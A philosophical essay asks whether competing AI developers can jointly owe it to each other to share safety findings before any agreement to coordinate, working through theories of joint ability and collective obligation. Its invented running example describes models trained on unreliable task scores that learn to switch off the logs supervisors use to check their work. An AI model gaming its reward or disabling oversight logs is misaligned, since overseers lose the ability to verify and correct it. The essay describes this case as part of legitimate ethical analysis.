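# Whether competing AI developers can owe it to share safety information before they have agreed to coordinate

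## The situation and the terms needed to describe it

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, compete for customers, staff and investment. Because they build their systems in similar ways, they also face many of the same dangers, and what one company learns from a failure might help another avoid a serious accident. Since at least 1970, when Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of individuals can be morally responsible, philosophers have debated what people owe in similar cases, where only their combined effort would prevent a harm and nobody has organised them. Whether the answers apply to rival companies that have not agreed to coordinate is a newer question.

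Suppose two developers, A and B, use the same method in the late stage of training, when a model practises long tasks and receives a score for each. A has found that once the tasks pass a certain length, the scores no longer reflect whether the model did the work properly. A cannot tell what models learn from the bad scores, or whether it is anything worse than sloppiness. At B, the bad scores have led some models to start switching off the logs that let a supervisor check their work. B's engineers have noticed this, but they suspect a fault in their own software and cannot find the cause. If either company had both pieces of information, it could repair the method and test whether the repair works. Neither knows what the other has found, and both plan to train larger models soon.

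This case is invented and simpler than a real one would be. If A and B have a duty here, they owe it mainly to the people the failure would hurt, much as witnesses of a car crash owe help to the driver and only secondarily to one another.

### Safety-relevant information and capability secrets

Safety-relevant information is knowledge one developer has that would help another avoid serious harm. It may concern a dangerous capability, a failed safeguard, an incident or a fix. Companies and governments already define it in roughly this way. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 covered "trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards", as quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, gives a more detailed list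 in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026): vulnerabilities (such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards), threats (someone trying to steal or tamper with a model) and "capabilities of concern", which include help with biological weapons and offensive hacking.

A capability secret, such as a recipe for mixing training data, is knowledge a rival would value for making a better or cheaper product. The same fact can be both a capability secret and safety information. If a company's model can break into well-defended computer systems unaided, that is a warning to other developers, but it also shows how far ahead the company is. A has a similar problem, because it can hardly explain where its scores go wrong without telling B something about how it trains.

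Sorting information by subject therefore helps little, and sorting it by use works somewhat better. Under the Frontier Model Forum's arrangement, recipients may use what they learn only for listed purposes, including evaluating safety, improving safeguards and fixing known safety gaps. B could then use A's half to fix its models but not to make them easier to sell. This rule requires a good deal of trust, since an engineer who has learned a useful training trick cannot unlearn it.

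Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, likewise distinguishes sharing incidents and near misses from exchanging safety methods, and treats competitively sensitive information as a separate legal concern. Companies' own promises tend to let the company decide what to share. Under one developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer may give governments model information, evaluation results and mitigation plans, subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information", and may consider telling other organisations too. The assessors gave the framework 50 per cent for sharing with peers and governments, and criticised its use of words like "may" and "aim to".

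Suppose for now that A can state its half on one page that reveals little else. This separates the question of whether A and B can have an obligation to share at all from the question of how much sharing would harm them commercially.

### What "before coordination" can mean

At least four different situations answer to the phrase, and a duty that makes sense in one may make none in another.

In the most extreme case, no message from A can reach B in time. A may not know that B exists, or B may work behind state secrecy that blocks all messages from outside.

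Instead, there may be no channel, but someone could build one. A knows that other companies use the method, but it has nowhere safe to send a warning of this kind and no reason to think that anyone at B has the job of reading one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a dedicated body for this, modeled on the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers through which companies in other industries warn one another about threats. Its founders would have to settle who may join, who sees what, who pays, and how members should describe and handle near misses. That is a fair amount of work, and someone would have to start it without knowing whether the others will join.

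In another situation, rivals can talk but have not agreed on anything. A's head of safety could phone her counterpart at B this afternoon, but they have no understanding about whether he will share information in return or what his company will do with what she tells him.

An agreement may also exist but not cover the matter. The Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed a sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum calls its scope deliberately narrow, and so far only the Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) share under it. If B is not a member, the agreement does not cover B. If both are members, A's half could still fall outside it, because a cautious lawyer might decide that a doubt about a training method, with no known bad result, is not a vulnerability, a threat or a capability of concern.

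The same company can be in several of these situations at once, because the situation depends on who the other party is and what the information is about. A member of the Forum has an agreement with five rivals, but may have only a telephone number for a sixth and no contact at a seventh.

Even with a working channel, B may not know that there is anything to ask for. It blames its own software, so it has no reason to think a rival could help. In most examples in the philosophical literature, by contrast, everyone can see the emergency. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, holds that this kind of ignorance cancels a duty. If a child is drowning in someone's swimming pool and the owner has no way of knowing that a child is anywhere near it, she argues, the owner has no obligation to attempt a rescue, because obligations must be of practical use to the person who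 has them. She also notes the alternative view that the obligation stands and ignorance only excuses the failure to meet it. The philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid gives knowledge an even larger role. In his view, the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together makes a collection of strangers collectively responsible, and this matters more than whether anyone has organised them.

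On either view, B's position seems a weak basis for a duty, at least until something prompts B to look further. A's is stronger because A knows that the method misbehaves and that others use it, which gives A some reason to think its half might matter to someone, even if it doesn't know whom. The Frontier Model Forum observes that voluntary sharing suits anomalies and near misses of this sort better than formal incident reporting does. It also observes that warnings fail to reach the people who need them when nobody is clearly responsible for receiving them.

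### Companies as members of a group

Most of the philosophy concerns human beings, but A and B are companies. A group agent is an organisation, such as a company, with a procedure for making decisions and acting on them as one. In *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher (2013) takes her tests for group agency from Christian List and Philip Pettit: the group must form beliefs and goals, be rational, act on the world, and do these things robustly, not by accident. Her examples include business corporations. If a company's board votes to disclose a finding, the disclosure is an act of the company even if some directors would rather keep quiet.

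An unstructured group consists of several agents with no shared decision procedure. Schwenkenbecher gives the examples of people in a supermarket queue and people who happen to be in the same lift. AI developers are such a group before they reach any agreement, since each can decide only for itself.

The theory allows group agents, such as companies, to take the place of individual passers-by. Collins (2019), in *The Tripartite Model*, uses "individual" for any individual agent, human or otherwise, and one of her examples of a group without a decision procedure is the international community, whose members are states. Albertzart (2025), in *Joint Abilities*, adds that group agents can act jointly with other group agents, as the countries in the Gulf War coalition of 1990–91 did. Moving from passers-by to companies is therefore a short step, but it is still an inference, as is everything below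 that applies these theories to A and B, because the theories were developed with people and states in mind. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, writes about AI, but she defends a shared responsibility to keep examining the technology in public discussion, which is much broader and looser than a duty of two companies to combine two facts.

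A group can easily change from one kind to the other without its members noticing. On Collins's permissive account, three friends at the beach who talk until they agree on lunch probably already form a collective, her word for a group agent, and she allows that corporations fixing prices together might form one too. By that standard, A and B might become a group agent with duties of its own without a treaty or a secretariat, if their safety teams began to settle matters by consensus on a weekly call and each company took itself to be bound by the results. The period "before coordination" could therefore be quite short.

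### Kinds of duty, and the role of ability

An individual duty belongs to one agent, who can discharge it alone. Someone who borrows a ladder has to give it back.

A group duty belongs to a group agent. Lawford-Smith imagines a furniture-removal company whose four men drop a piano on a child. The company has a duty to lift the piano off. No man can lift it alone, so none of them has that duty. Each man must instead take a share of the weight that fits his strength, provided he believes the others will take theirs.

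A joint duty is one that several agents hold together and can fulfil only together. It belongs neither to each of them alone nor to a group agent. In Schwenkenbecher's example, five strangers witness a road accident. Two secure the site, another calls the police and an ambulance, and the other two pull the unconscious driver out and give first aid. None of them could have saved him alone, and they have no constitution or voting rule that would make them a group agent. If there was a duty to save him, she argues, the five held it together, as two people perform a dance together. For A and B, the joint duty would be to combine the two halves of the finding.

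A contributory duty is one member's duty to do its part in what a joint duty requires. For one of the witnesses, that might be warning the traffic, and for A it would be handing over its half. On Schwenkenbecher's account, a member owes its part until it has reason to believe either that the group has reached the goal or that others whose help is necessary will not give it. Rival companies usually have some reason to believe the second, so whether they still owe their part will often depend on how strong that reason has to be.

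These duties all concern what to do next. Who deserves blame afterwards is a separate question, and Collins warns against inferring the answer to one from the answer to the other.

According to the principle that ought implies can, no one has a duty to do what they are unable to do. In Albertzart's more exact version, an agent who has a moral duty to do something at a given time has both the ability and the opportunity to do it at that time. Opportunity matters here because A's engineers may be able to write a clear warning but have no way of delivering it. The time matters too, because a channel that does not exist today may exist next month.

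Given this principle, the dispute about A and B is mostly about ability. Repairing the method takes both halves of the finding, and A and B have one each, so neither can make the repair alone and neither has a duty to make it alone. The pair is not an agent, so if only agents can bear duties, as Schwenkenbecher and many others accept, the pair as a unit has no duty either. The failure could then hurt a great many people without anyone having neglected a duty to prevent it. Schwenkenbecher finds the same conclusion about the five witnesses unsatisfying and somewhat counterintuitive. That does not refute it, and anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion about A and B has to explain who is able to do what.

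When a group succeeds by luck, that does not show it was able to succeed. Albertzart repeats Collins's example of fifty delegates at a philosophy conference who all hit the bull's eye at darts one evening by fluke. Similarly, if A and B happened to publish their halves in the same week and a reader happened to connect them, that would be little evidence that the two companies had been able to share what they knew. Philosophers disagree about what more than luck is needed for several agents to be able to do something together.

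This debate has produced three positions on who bears the duty. Schwenkenbecher holds that the members of an unstructured group can have a duty together, provided they can fulfill it together. Collins holds that a group with no decision procedure cannot bear a duty of its own, but that each member may have a duty to act in response to the others with the aim of bringing about the outcome. Blomberg and Petersson (2024), in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, hold that several agents have an obligation together only if each can see the situation from the group's perspective and deliberate about what they ought to do together.

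## The case that developers can hold a duty together

Schwenkenbecher holds that A and B can have a duty together if they can fulfil it together, a view that goes back to an example of Virginia Held's. In 1970 Held imagined one person beating another to death in front of several bystanders. None could have stopped the attacker alone, but two or more very probably could have, without serious injury. In a passage that Schwenkenbecher quotes, Held wrote that we would hold the random collection of people "morally responsible for its failure to act as a group". She had in mind situations in which anyone could see what needed doing. Where that is less clear, she thought, people may instead be responsible for not finding a way to decide what to do.

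Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *Joint Moral Duties*, describes a real case of this kind, reported by the Associated Press in September 2011, in which a motorcyclist was trapped under a burning car. Too few passers-by tried to lift the car at first, but eventually eight of them raised it and he survived. Schwenkenbecher holds that the passers-by, like the five witnesses of the road accident, together had a duty to do what none of them could do alone.

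Schwenkenbecher disagrees with Held about who failed the victim of the beating. Held blames the group, but Schwenkenbecher thinks there was no group over and above the bystanders that could have had a duty. In her view, the bystanders jointly had an ordinary moral obligation. Critics who reject joint duties face a difficulty of their own. Lawford-Smith accepts that, at the burning car, each passer-by has a duty to help with the lifting but nobody has a duty to get the man out.

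Schwenkenbecher's 2020 chapter *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations* calls these cases of joint necessity, because it takes at least two agents to produce the result. The necessity is strict if there are exactly as many possible contributors as the task requires, and wide if there are more. When it is strict, any contributor can make the effort fail by not taking part. A and B are in that position as long as nobody else has noticed that the scores go wrong. If a third company, C, has noticed too, then either A or C could tell B, and A's silence would no longer guarantee failure. Schwenkenbecher denies that contributors always owe less when the necessity is wide.

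### Four conditions for joint ability

Since A and B can have the duty only if they have the ability, a good deal depends on what the ability is. According to Schwenkenbecher, two agents have the joint ability to do something if there is at least one combination of actions, one for each of them, that meets these conditions:

1. Each agent has its action as a genuine option.
2. If both agents act in the right way, the two actions produce the result.
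3. The actions are compatible, so that both can take place.
4. The agents are capable of performing the actions with a view to combining them.

She adds the last condition to exclude luck. Each agent must be in a position to act as part of something they do together, not merely in a way that happens to fit with what the other does.

A and B can combine their actions in two ways. A can describe the bad scores while B's engineers compare the description with their missing logs, or B can describe the logs while A's engineers make the comparison. Either way, one company must send the information and the other must understand it, so one message might be enough, but neither company can succeed alone.

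The table shows how the conditions apply to the four situations that "before coordination" can describe. Schwenkenbecher's examples are passers-by, neighbours and voters, so the results for AI developers are an inference from her theory.

| Condition | No message can arrive in time | No channel, but someone could build one | They can talk but have agreed on nothing | An agreement exists but does not cover this |
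|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each can do its part | No | Not yet | Yes | Yes, outside the agreement |
| The parts produce the repair | No, since one part never arrives | Yes, once a message can reach the right team | Yes, if the right team reads it | Yes, if the right team reads it |
| The parts are compatible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They could combine the parts on purpose | No | Not while B blames its own software | Not while B blames its own software | Not while B blames its own software |

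The "not yet" in the second column depends on what counts as a genuine option. A could put its page on a public website today. That would be reckless for some findings, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, which is as useful to an attacker as to a rival's engineers. But A's page only reports that a way of scoring long tasks breaks down, which seems of little use to an attacker. For findings like this one, "no channel" may mean only that there is no private channel. Still, publishing the page wouldn't ensure that anyone at B reads it.

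Compatibility looks like the easiest condition to meet, even when the companies' own rules block an exchange. If A's lawyers allow it to send its half only after it receives B's, and B's lawyers have the same rule, neither company can send first. But either company could change its rule. Schwenkenbecher requires only one workable combination of actions, so the companies in this standoff are still able to share, even though they are unwilling.

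A and B fail the fourth condition in every column, even when each has the other's telephone number. Schwenkenbecher distinguishes two kinds of ignorance that can undermine joint ability. A person may never have heard of a problem, or may have a false belief about it. B is ignorant in both ways, since it has never heard of A's finding and wrongly suspects its own software. Schwenkenbecher gives the example of people during the industrial revolution, who could have reduced warming if enough of them had burned less coal. Yet she holds that they were not jointly able to prevent it, because without knowing of the harm they could not intend their actions as part of an effort to avoid it.

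One could read her more leniently. She says that the agents must be able "in principle" to combine their actions, and B's engineers could do that if somebody told them there was something to combine. She also says that the members of a group need not each know how to solve a problem, as long as they have enough expertise between them. A and B have that expertise, whereas nobody in 1800 had it about the climate. But the stricter reading fits her examples better, because each passer-by at the burning car knew that there was a man to rescue, while B doesn't know that there is a shared problem.

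That makes the failure real, but in the last two columns it takes little effort to fix. Schwenkenbecher observes that public information campaigns create joint ability, because once people know about a shared problem and what each of them can do about it, they can act with the others in mind. A sentence or two from A could have the same effect on B.

### Ability without communication, and ability by degrees

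Schwenkenbecher's works differ on whether people can have a joint duty when they cannot communicate or don't know that the others exist. In 2014 she adopted a demanding definition of joint action from Philip Pettit and David Schweikard. Each participant must intend that they act together, intend to do their own part, believe that the others intend to do theirs, and intend their own part because of that belief. They must also have a common belief that these conditions are met. Schwenkenbecher concluded that such people could not have a joint duty because they can hardly meet all these conditions.

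By 2020 Schwenkenbecher had an example in which people can hold a duty together without first agreeing to coordinate. Two people live on opposite shores of a protected lake. The local council instructs each of them to keep dirty water out of it, and tells each that every neighbour has received the same instruction. Neither can keep the lake clean alone, and they never speak. She holds that they are jointly obliged to protect the lake, although they don't act together in the strict sense.

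This helps A and B less than it might seem, because the council has already coordinated the neighbours by giving each a clear task, and they need nothing from one another except that each does their part. If a regulator told every developer to stop training on tasks above a certain length, A and B could share a duty to comply without communicating. They could not share a duty to combine two findings in that way, because combining them requires one company to give information to the other.

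Joint ability also comes in degrees. The passers-by, who can see and hear one another and need only lift, are at the top of Schwenkenbecher's scale. She puts a psychologist in China and a dairy farmer in southern France at the bottom, with no joint ability, because neither knows the other exists. In between, obstacles to communication and limits on what each member can do reduce joint ability, until success becomes so unlikely that there is no duty. That point is hard to locate, and Schwenkenbecher thinks judgements about which obligations bind us in the end will always be somewhat approximate.

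On this scale, A and B's ability is near zero if no message can get through, and it rises as someone builds a channel. It is probably highest for two companies whose agreement doesn't cover the matter, since they already have secure ways to send messages and people who read them. A gap in an agreement is a much smaller obstacle than having no agreement, even if a lawyer might say in both cases that nothing requires the companies to share. The answer can also change from month to month, and Felix Pinkert's theory allows for this by attaching every joint obligation to a time.

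### How much the companies must believe

Pinkert's 2014 account, which builds on Held, makes explicit what each member has to believe. As the philosopher Bill Wringe restates it in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, a group is immediately able to do something if exactly one pattern of action stands out as the way to do it, and every member believes that it must do its own part for the group to succeed. A group that doesn't meet these conditions may still be able to succeed in stages, if something it can do now would make it able to do the next thing. In that case, the relevant members must believe that each stage leads to the next.

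The passers-by satisfy the first version as soon as they see the car, but A and B don't, because neither sees an obvious thing they should do together. A and B might satisfy the version with stages, starting with a telephone call, if A believed that a call would lead to an exchange of safety information. But B has no such belief, and it is unclear whether B counts as a relevant member before A calls.

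Wringe thinks Pinkert requires too much belief. He imagines rescuers trying to save a drowning crew. At each moment they can see only how to reach the next person, and at the start none of them thinks they can save everyone, but they do. If they succeeded not just by luck, but would also have done so in most similar circumstances, it seems right to say that they were able to save everyone all along. Wringe reaches the same conclusion about a second version, in which the rescuers merely hope that their efforts will work.

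An equivalent for developers would be engineers who meet every few months to talk about odd training runs, without expecting to solve anything. If these meetings would usually bring A's scores and B's logs into the same conversation, then by Wringe's standard the two companies are able to combine them, whatever their managers believe. The companies don't meet the standard if this would happen only by luck.

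Wringe also argues that failing to think of an action does not excuse someone from an obligation to do it. A father on a business trip has promised to bring home a birthday present, but through laziness or disorganisation he never realises he has a free afternoon for shopping. He is not released from his promise, because he could have bought the present. Wringe sees no good reason to be more lenient with groups. He adds that if a group had an obligation only when it believed it would succeed, any member could reduce everyone's obligations by spreading pessimism. Even if spreading pessimism were wrong, he thinks, escaping a weighty obligation should not be that easy.

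The point about pessimism is serious for competing companies because a developer that would rather not share has an incentive to tell its rivals that sharing never works, and they have an incentive to agree. On Pinkert's account, they would have no joint duty if they all came to believe this, which seems to excuse them too easily.

But the argument works better against pessimism and carelessness than against ignorance like B's. The father knew that he had a son with a birthday, while B has no idea that A has found anything. Schwenkenbecher holds that what people ought to do depends on the evidence they can obtain, provided that they have looked for it conscientiously. B may blame its own software for a while. But if weeks go by, its engineers find no fault, and nobody thinks to ask whether other companies have seen the same thing, B starts to look more like the father.

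### Why the joint duty is supposed to come first

Defenders of the view also claim that the joint duty explains the contributory duties. On their account, A has a duty to hand over its half of the information because A and B together have a duty to combine the halves. If the contributory duties explained the joint duty instead, the joint duty would only be a way of talking about two separate duties.

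The main example in Wringe's *Collective Obligations*, called *Office*, closely resembles the case of the two developers. Two people share a room whose roof has begun to collapse in bad weather, and they can reach the person responsible only by email. One understands roofs but cannot use email, and the other is skilled with computers but knows nothing about roofs. Together they can send a useful warning. Wringe claims that the pair has an obligation to send it, and that this is why one ought to dictate and the other type. He adds that it need not be obvious to them how they should collaborate, or even that collaborating would help.

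His first argument appeals to how people justify themselves. Suppose the roof expert finds the wizard repugnant, perhaps as a malicious gossip or a convicted criminal, and asks why she should have to deal with him. A natural answer is that, like it or not, they are in this together and neither can solve the problem alone. That answer explains her obligation by appealing to an obligation they share.

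In the second argument, the roof expert and the computer wizard exchange abilities. Each now has a different task, but they ought to send the same warning. Wringe infers that their shared obligation is more basic than their individual ones, because only the individual ones change. This inference seems too quick, because someone who believes only in individual duties can say that each person had the same general duty before and after the exchange, to do what they could to get a warning sent, and that only the means changed.

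Wringe considers a rival theory of roughly this sort, on which each person has a basic obligation to cooperate with others against harms that nobody can prevent alone. He objects that it gets the experience of such situations backwards. A person who saw the roof sagging and thought "here's a problem, now I must find someone to help me with it" would be oddly detached from the colleague at the next desk. That may be true in an office, but it is less persuasive about companies that have spent years trying to beat each other and would not naturally think first of "our problem". Wringe allows that the detached response is understandable, and even appropriate, in some situations.

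The argument from surplus contributors is better. Schwenkenbecher describes three people standing near a heavy table that takes two people to lift and has no room for a third. They can't all have a duty to lift, since three lifters would fail, and nothing picks out any particular two. She concludes that the three jointly have an obligation to make sure that two of them lift and the other keeps out of the way. Each has a definite task only once they have worked out who does what.

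The philosopher Gunnar Björnsson gives a related example of three people who pollute a lake. If two of them are going to stop, the fish will survive whatever the third does, so it is hard to see how she could have an obligation to save them. The same is true of each of the three, depending on what the other two do. Yet the three together do seem to have an obligation to save the fish. That obligation seems to be shared by nature, since none of them has it individually.

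When only A and B are involved, neither company's contribution is redundant, because the repair requires both. If a third company, C, is about to warn B, a warning from A adds nothing, and vice versa. But a second warning does no harm, so A and C could each have a duty to warn B unless they know that someone else has. On the individual view, we can therefore usually identify who ought to share what, but it is harder to identify who ought to have prevented the accident. On the joint view, A, B and C together ought to have prevented it, and if they all kept quiet, they jointly failed the people who were hurt, in addition to each failing to share information.

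Wringe also says that if a group has an obligation all things considered, each member has some obligation to do its part, provided two conditions hold. First, the other members must be doing their parts, or be reasonably likely to, or be reasonably likely to if this member did its own. Second, the member's doing its part must not make the group less likely to succeed. Under the first condition, developer A cannot excuse itself by pointing out that developer B has shared no safety information if B would probably share once A had.

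### Whether a few companies do better than strangers

In some ways companies are better placed than passers-by to act together. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum know one another and will still be there next year, whereas the people around the burning car had only a few minutes. Wringe hopes that individuals can learn to watch for chances to contribute to joint efforts, and a company can assign an employee to do this.

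The fact that the members are organisations is not an obstacle either. Toni Erskine, a political theorist whom Schwenkenbecher cites, is one of several writers who treat states as moral agents capable of having duties, and Albertzart's example of the Gulf War coalition shows that such agents can act jointly. However, members of a coalition have usually agreed on an aim before they are called a coalition, whereas A and B have not yet discovered that they share one.

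The companies do worse on clarity. Schwenkenbecher thinks that a joint duty requires a concrete aim, a concrete group, a fairly obvious solution and limited sacrifice. Her examples meet all these conditions and are also emergencies. Outside emergencies, she suspects, joint duties to assist would be much less stringent and would less often outweigh other considerations. Staff at A have an unexplained irregularity in their scores, which some of them may think harmless, and this is much less clear than a man under a car.

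Companies can also disagree about what to do with a finding. A might prefer to tell B privately, while B might prefer that both go to a government institute first, and each might have good reasons. Schwenkenbecher accepts that reasonable disagreement about the best joint option can cancel a collective obligation if willing agents cannot easily resolve the disagreement. The agents must be willing because otherwise a company could escape the obligation by disagreeing with everything.

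Wringe discusses Lawford-Smith's example of the German army in 1940. She holds that its soldiers could not have launched a coup against Hitler, because they reasonably distrusted one another and so had no means of coordinating one. Wringe answers that they would have stopped him if each had tried in the right way, so in a sense they could have. If they had no obligation to try, he suggests, the danger of betrayal and the suffering that would follow might explain why better than inability does.

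If distrust removes the ability to act together, then rivals that have given each other good reason for suspicion have no joint duty, however little they would lose by sharing. If distrust only makes acting riskier, then it matters how much they stand to lose. A soldier who confided in the wrong comrade could expect to die, whereas a developer that sends one page to the wrong rival may lose a little of its lead. Wringe's treatment seems better here because it gives commercial suspicion less weight than mortal danger.

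Joint duties can demand too much. Schwenkenbecher treats them as pro tanto duties, which means that weightier considerations can override them. She would weigh each participant's sacrifice separately against the good at stake, without adding the sacrifices up. A joint duty is too demanding if it would require even one indispensable participant to give up something of disproportionate moral worth. A would therefore have to show that its own loss was out of proportion to the accident, not that sharing would cost the whole industry a fortune. That would be hard as long as A's half fits on one page that gives little away.

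Duties to shareholders also have to be weighed. Wringe allows that a corporation's duty to its shareholders might outweigh some of what it owes its employees in fairness, but not its obligation not to hire contract killers to murder its rivals' chief executives. Withholding a safety warning from a rival falls somewhere between these two cases, and the duty to shareholders is probably less able to justify it as the danger becomes more serious and more certain.

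### Large groups, and groups of unknown size

The theory's defenders do not extend it to everyone who might be able to help. In 2013 Schwenkenbecher denied that humanity as a whole has a duty to mitigate climate change or end global poverty. She argued that people are too numerous and too scattered to form a common goal or to judge whether others will do their share, and that most problems of that size call for action by organised groups. She presented this as an empirical claim about what humanity can do at present, and smaller groups might still have such duties. Wringe disagrees and defends obligations that fall on humanity as a whole.

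Schwenkenbecher has since moved some way towards his view. In *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), she says that her views have shifted and gives a qualified defence of obligations shared by very large groups. She writes that many people will be in no position to start a collective effort, and that they meet their obligation by contributing to an existing one. An example in her 2020 chapter helps to explain the change. Protecting a population from an infectious disease may require around nine in ten people to accept a vaccine. That group is enormous and unorganised, yet each person who has heard the public health advice knows what to do. The example suggests that clear tasks matter more than small numbers. This makes it harder to argue that AI developers share a duty, because their tasks are unclear, even though they are few.

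No one has a complete list of developers. Some companies train models without announcing it, and a state may conceal a project. In 2014 Schwenkenbecher argued that a joint duty requires a concrete group, because otherwise no one can establish what the members can do or how much doing it would burden them. If she meant that every member must be known, a single unlisted developer could prevent all the others from having a joint duty, which would be absurd.

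A later formulation avoids this. *Knowing When We Have Collective Moral Obligations* (Schwenkenbecher 2021) requires that certain agents can address a problem collectively but not individually, and that conscientious deliberation would lead all of them, or a sufficiently large subset, to believe that some joint option is morally best. The number of agents needed depends on the task. Repairing the training method takes two companies, one with each half, however many others exist. Ensuring that nobody goes on using the faulty method takes every company that uses it, including any that the rest have never heard of. The known companies have no more joint ability with those unknown companies than the psychologist has with the dairy farmer. The most the known companies could jointly owe is to make the repair and tell everyone they can reach.

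A is in a worse position than this suggests, because it doesn't know which company has the other half of the information. It can only say that its group includes whoever has seen something strange while using the method. People who need a vaccine don't have a list of the others either, but each knows that the advice applies to them, whereas B doesn't yet know that A's description fits it. If A published the description, B's engineers could recognise their own case in it, even if nobody at A had heard of B.

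## The case that only each developer can hold a duty

Critics of joint duties accept that A and B each have duties concerning the fault in their training method, but deny that the pair owes anything further. Lawford-Smith (2015) argues in *What ‘We’?* that philosophers and campaigners are wrong to tell an unorganised group what it ought to do. The group cannot act on the instruction, and members who hear it often learn nothing about what they should do themselves.

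She allows that such talk is sometimes harmless shorthand. Suppose a supermarket will stop handing out plastic bags only if no customer complains. "The customers should not complain" then means that each customer should keep quiet, because a single complaint would ruin the plan. A and B seem to be in the same position, since the repair needs a contribution from both. "A and B ought to combine their findings" could simply mean that each ought to do its part.

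Another of her examples complicates this. Three friends find a broken-down car that will start only if all three push. Two dislike the driver, refuse to help and sit down by the road. Lawford-Smith denies that the third friend should push alone, but holds that this friend should push if the others do or show that they are willing to. Success in the supermarket example also depends on everyone, so the cases probably differ because the two friends openly refuse. If so, A and B each have a plain duty to do their part until one of them refuses, and after that the other's duty depends on the refuser changing its mind.

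### Why a pair of companies cannot try

Lawford-Smith's argument against the duties of unstructured groups starts from the principle that ought implies can and adds three premises:

1. "Can" here means more than mere possibility.
2. To test whether an agent is able to do something, we ask whether it would be likely to succeed if it tried.
3. An unstructured group cannot try to do anything.

It follows that such a group has no abilities of the relevant sort, and therefore no duties.

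To support the premise about possibility, she describes a student who misses a protest against higher fees because her flatmate has locked her in the bathroom. A friend who pointed out on the phone that the laws of nature do not stop her from being at the protest would be missing the point. "Likely to succeed" means having a better than even chance, or higher if the context demands it.

The argument depends mainly on the premise about trying. A person tries to do things by forming intentions, and a company's decision procedure plays a similar role. University students as a group have neither, so Lawford-Smith finds it hard to say what it would mean for the group to try to protest. Likewise, A's management can decide to warn B, and B's management can decide to investigate, but nobody can decide on behalf of the pair.

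One could drop the test of trying and ask only whether a group would reliably produce the result. This looser test still excludes lucky successes, such as the fifty bull's eyes or Lawford-Smith's example of a cattle farm that closes because too many regular customers happen not to order that month. Her example of prisoners in a forced-labour camp is harder to dismiss. They cannot talk to one another, but each is prepared to die for freedom, so a single act of disobedience would reliably set off all the others.

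Lawford-Smith's first answer is that perhaps the prisoners' shared values and expectations take the place of a leader or a procedure, in which case they already form a group agent. This concedes a lot to defenders of joint duties, because Held's bystanders might then be a group agent with a duty to stop the attacker. She is more confident in her second answer, that we can explain the uprising by describing the prisoners individually. Each prisoner is responsive, meaning that they notice when a good result needs several people and fit their own actions to those of the others. A student is responsive in this sense if she sees others painting signs for a protest and starts fixing the signs to sticks.

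A and B are in a very different position from the prisoners. B cannot see what happens inside A, and neither company has a familiar role to take on when its results look odd.

### Whether two companies can try together

Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, rejects the premise that unstructured groups cannot try. He argues that a group tries to do something when each member acts on its willingness to do its part if the others do theirs, and that some groups succeed this way. Anything that can succeed by trying can act, and is therefore an agent, so Aas concludes that some unstructured groups are agents. Blomberg and Petersson (2020) also reply to Lawford-Smith that several agents can arguably try together, which amounts to each trying to do its part.

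The reply seems right but incomplete. It makes sense to speak of A and B trying to combine their findings, and if they tried, they would probably succeed. But their trying together would consist only of A's trying and B's trying. Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, points out that anyone who identifies a group's trying with its members' trying has a reason to stop talking about the group's trying altogether. Lawford-Smith could likewise say that if the joint effort is only two individual efforts, there seems to be no need for a joint duty beyond the two individual ones.

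Aas also says that an unstructured group has an obligation if each member has an individual duty to be ready to do its part and their readiness makes it sufficiently likely that the group will act. The passers-by at the burning car plausibly meet both conditions. A and B fail the second, because even if both are ready to share, nothing will happen while B does not know there is anything to share. Aas presents the conditions only as sufficient, so A and B could still have a joint duty, but his argument does not support one until somebody makes contact.

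### Able to share, but not obliged to

Most philosophers in this debate hold either that unstructured groups have both abilities and obligations or that they have neither. Collins holds that they have abilities but not obligations.

Collins ascribes abilities to groups to mark the difference between outcomes that people produce together and outcomes that arise without them. Suppose thousands of people wear a path through a forest by walking the same way over many years. None of them planned it or could have cleared it alone, but it still matters that people made the path and that it isn't a quirk of how the plants grew. On Collins's definition, a group is able to produce an outcome if each member is able to behave in a way that belongs to some pattern across the group, and that pattern would robustly secure the outcome. The members need not know about the pattern or intend to contribute to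 it.

In one of her examples, two investigative journalists, Anna and Berta, work independently, and each knows a different scandalous fact about the government. The government would fall if both facts came out, so together the journalists are able to bring it down. Likewise, A and B are able to repair the training method if a message could pass between them and reach engineers who would understand it. B's mistaken belief about its own software does not remove this ability, though it would on the stricter reading of Schwenkenbecher's conditions.

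Being unwilling to act does not make a group unable to act either. Collins thinks humanity is able to have everyone who can touch their nose do so at four o'clock next Tuesday, and that this won't happen only because people have no reason to do it. She considers this important for politics because it prevents people from claiming to be unable when they are merely unwilling. Companies that could easily warn one another but choose not to could not claim to be unable either.

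Her argument against obligations is short. Unstructured groups cannot make decisions, and only something that can make decisions can have an obligation.

Collins defends the claim about decisions by examining cases where an unstructured group might seem to make one. Every human being might decide to halt climate change, but each would control only her own decision. People on an internet forum might argue until they all agreed, but each would still have made up her own mind. Conditional promises look more like a joint decision, as when I say that I'll go for a walk if you will, and you say that in that case you will. Collins thinks these exchanges help to cause what each person does but are not a joint decision. If A's head of safety told her counterpart at B that A would send its page if B sent its logs, and he agreed, each company would still have made its own decision.

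Collins supports the other premise by appealing to the purpose of obligations, which is to guide action, either directly or through other people's demands and advice. We make demands of adults, corporations and states, but not of infants or volcanoes. Someone with a good excuse for not meeting an obligation may still owe an apology or compensation, whereas something that cannot make decisions owes nothing afterwards. She takes this as a sign that it never had an obligation.

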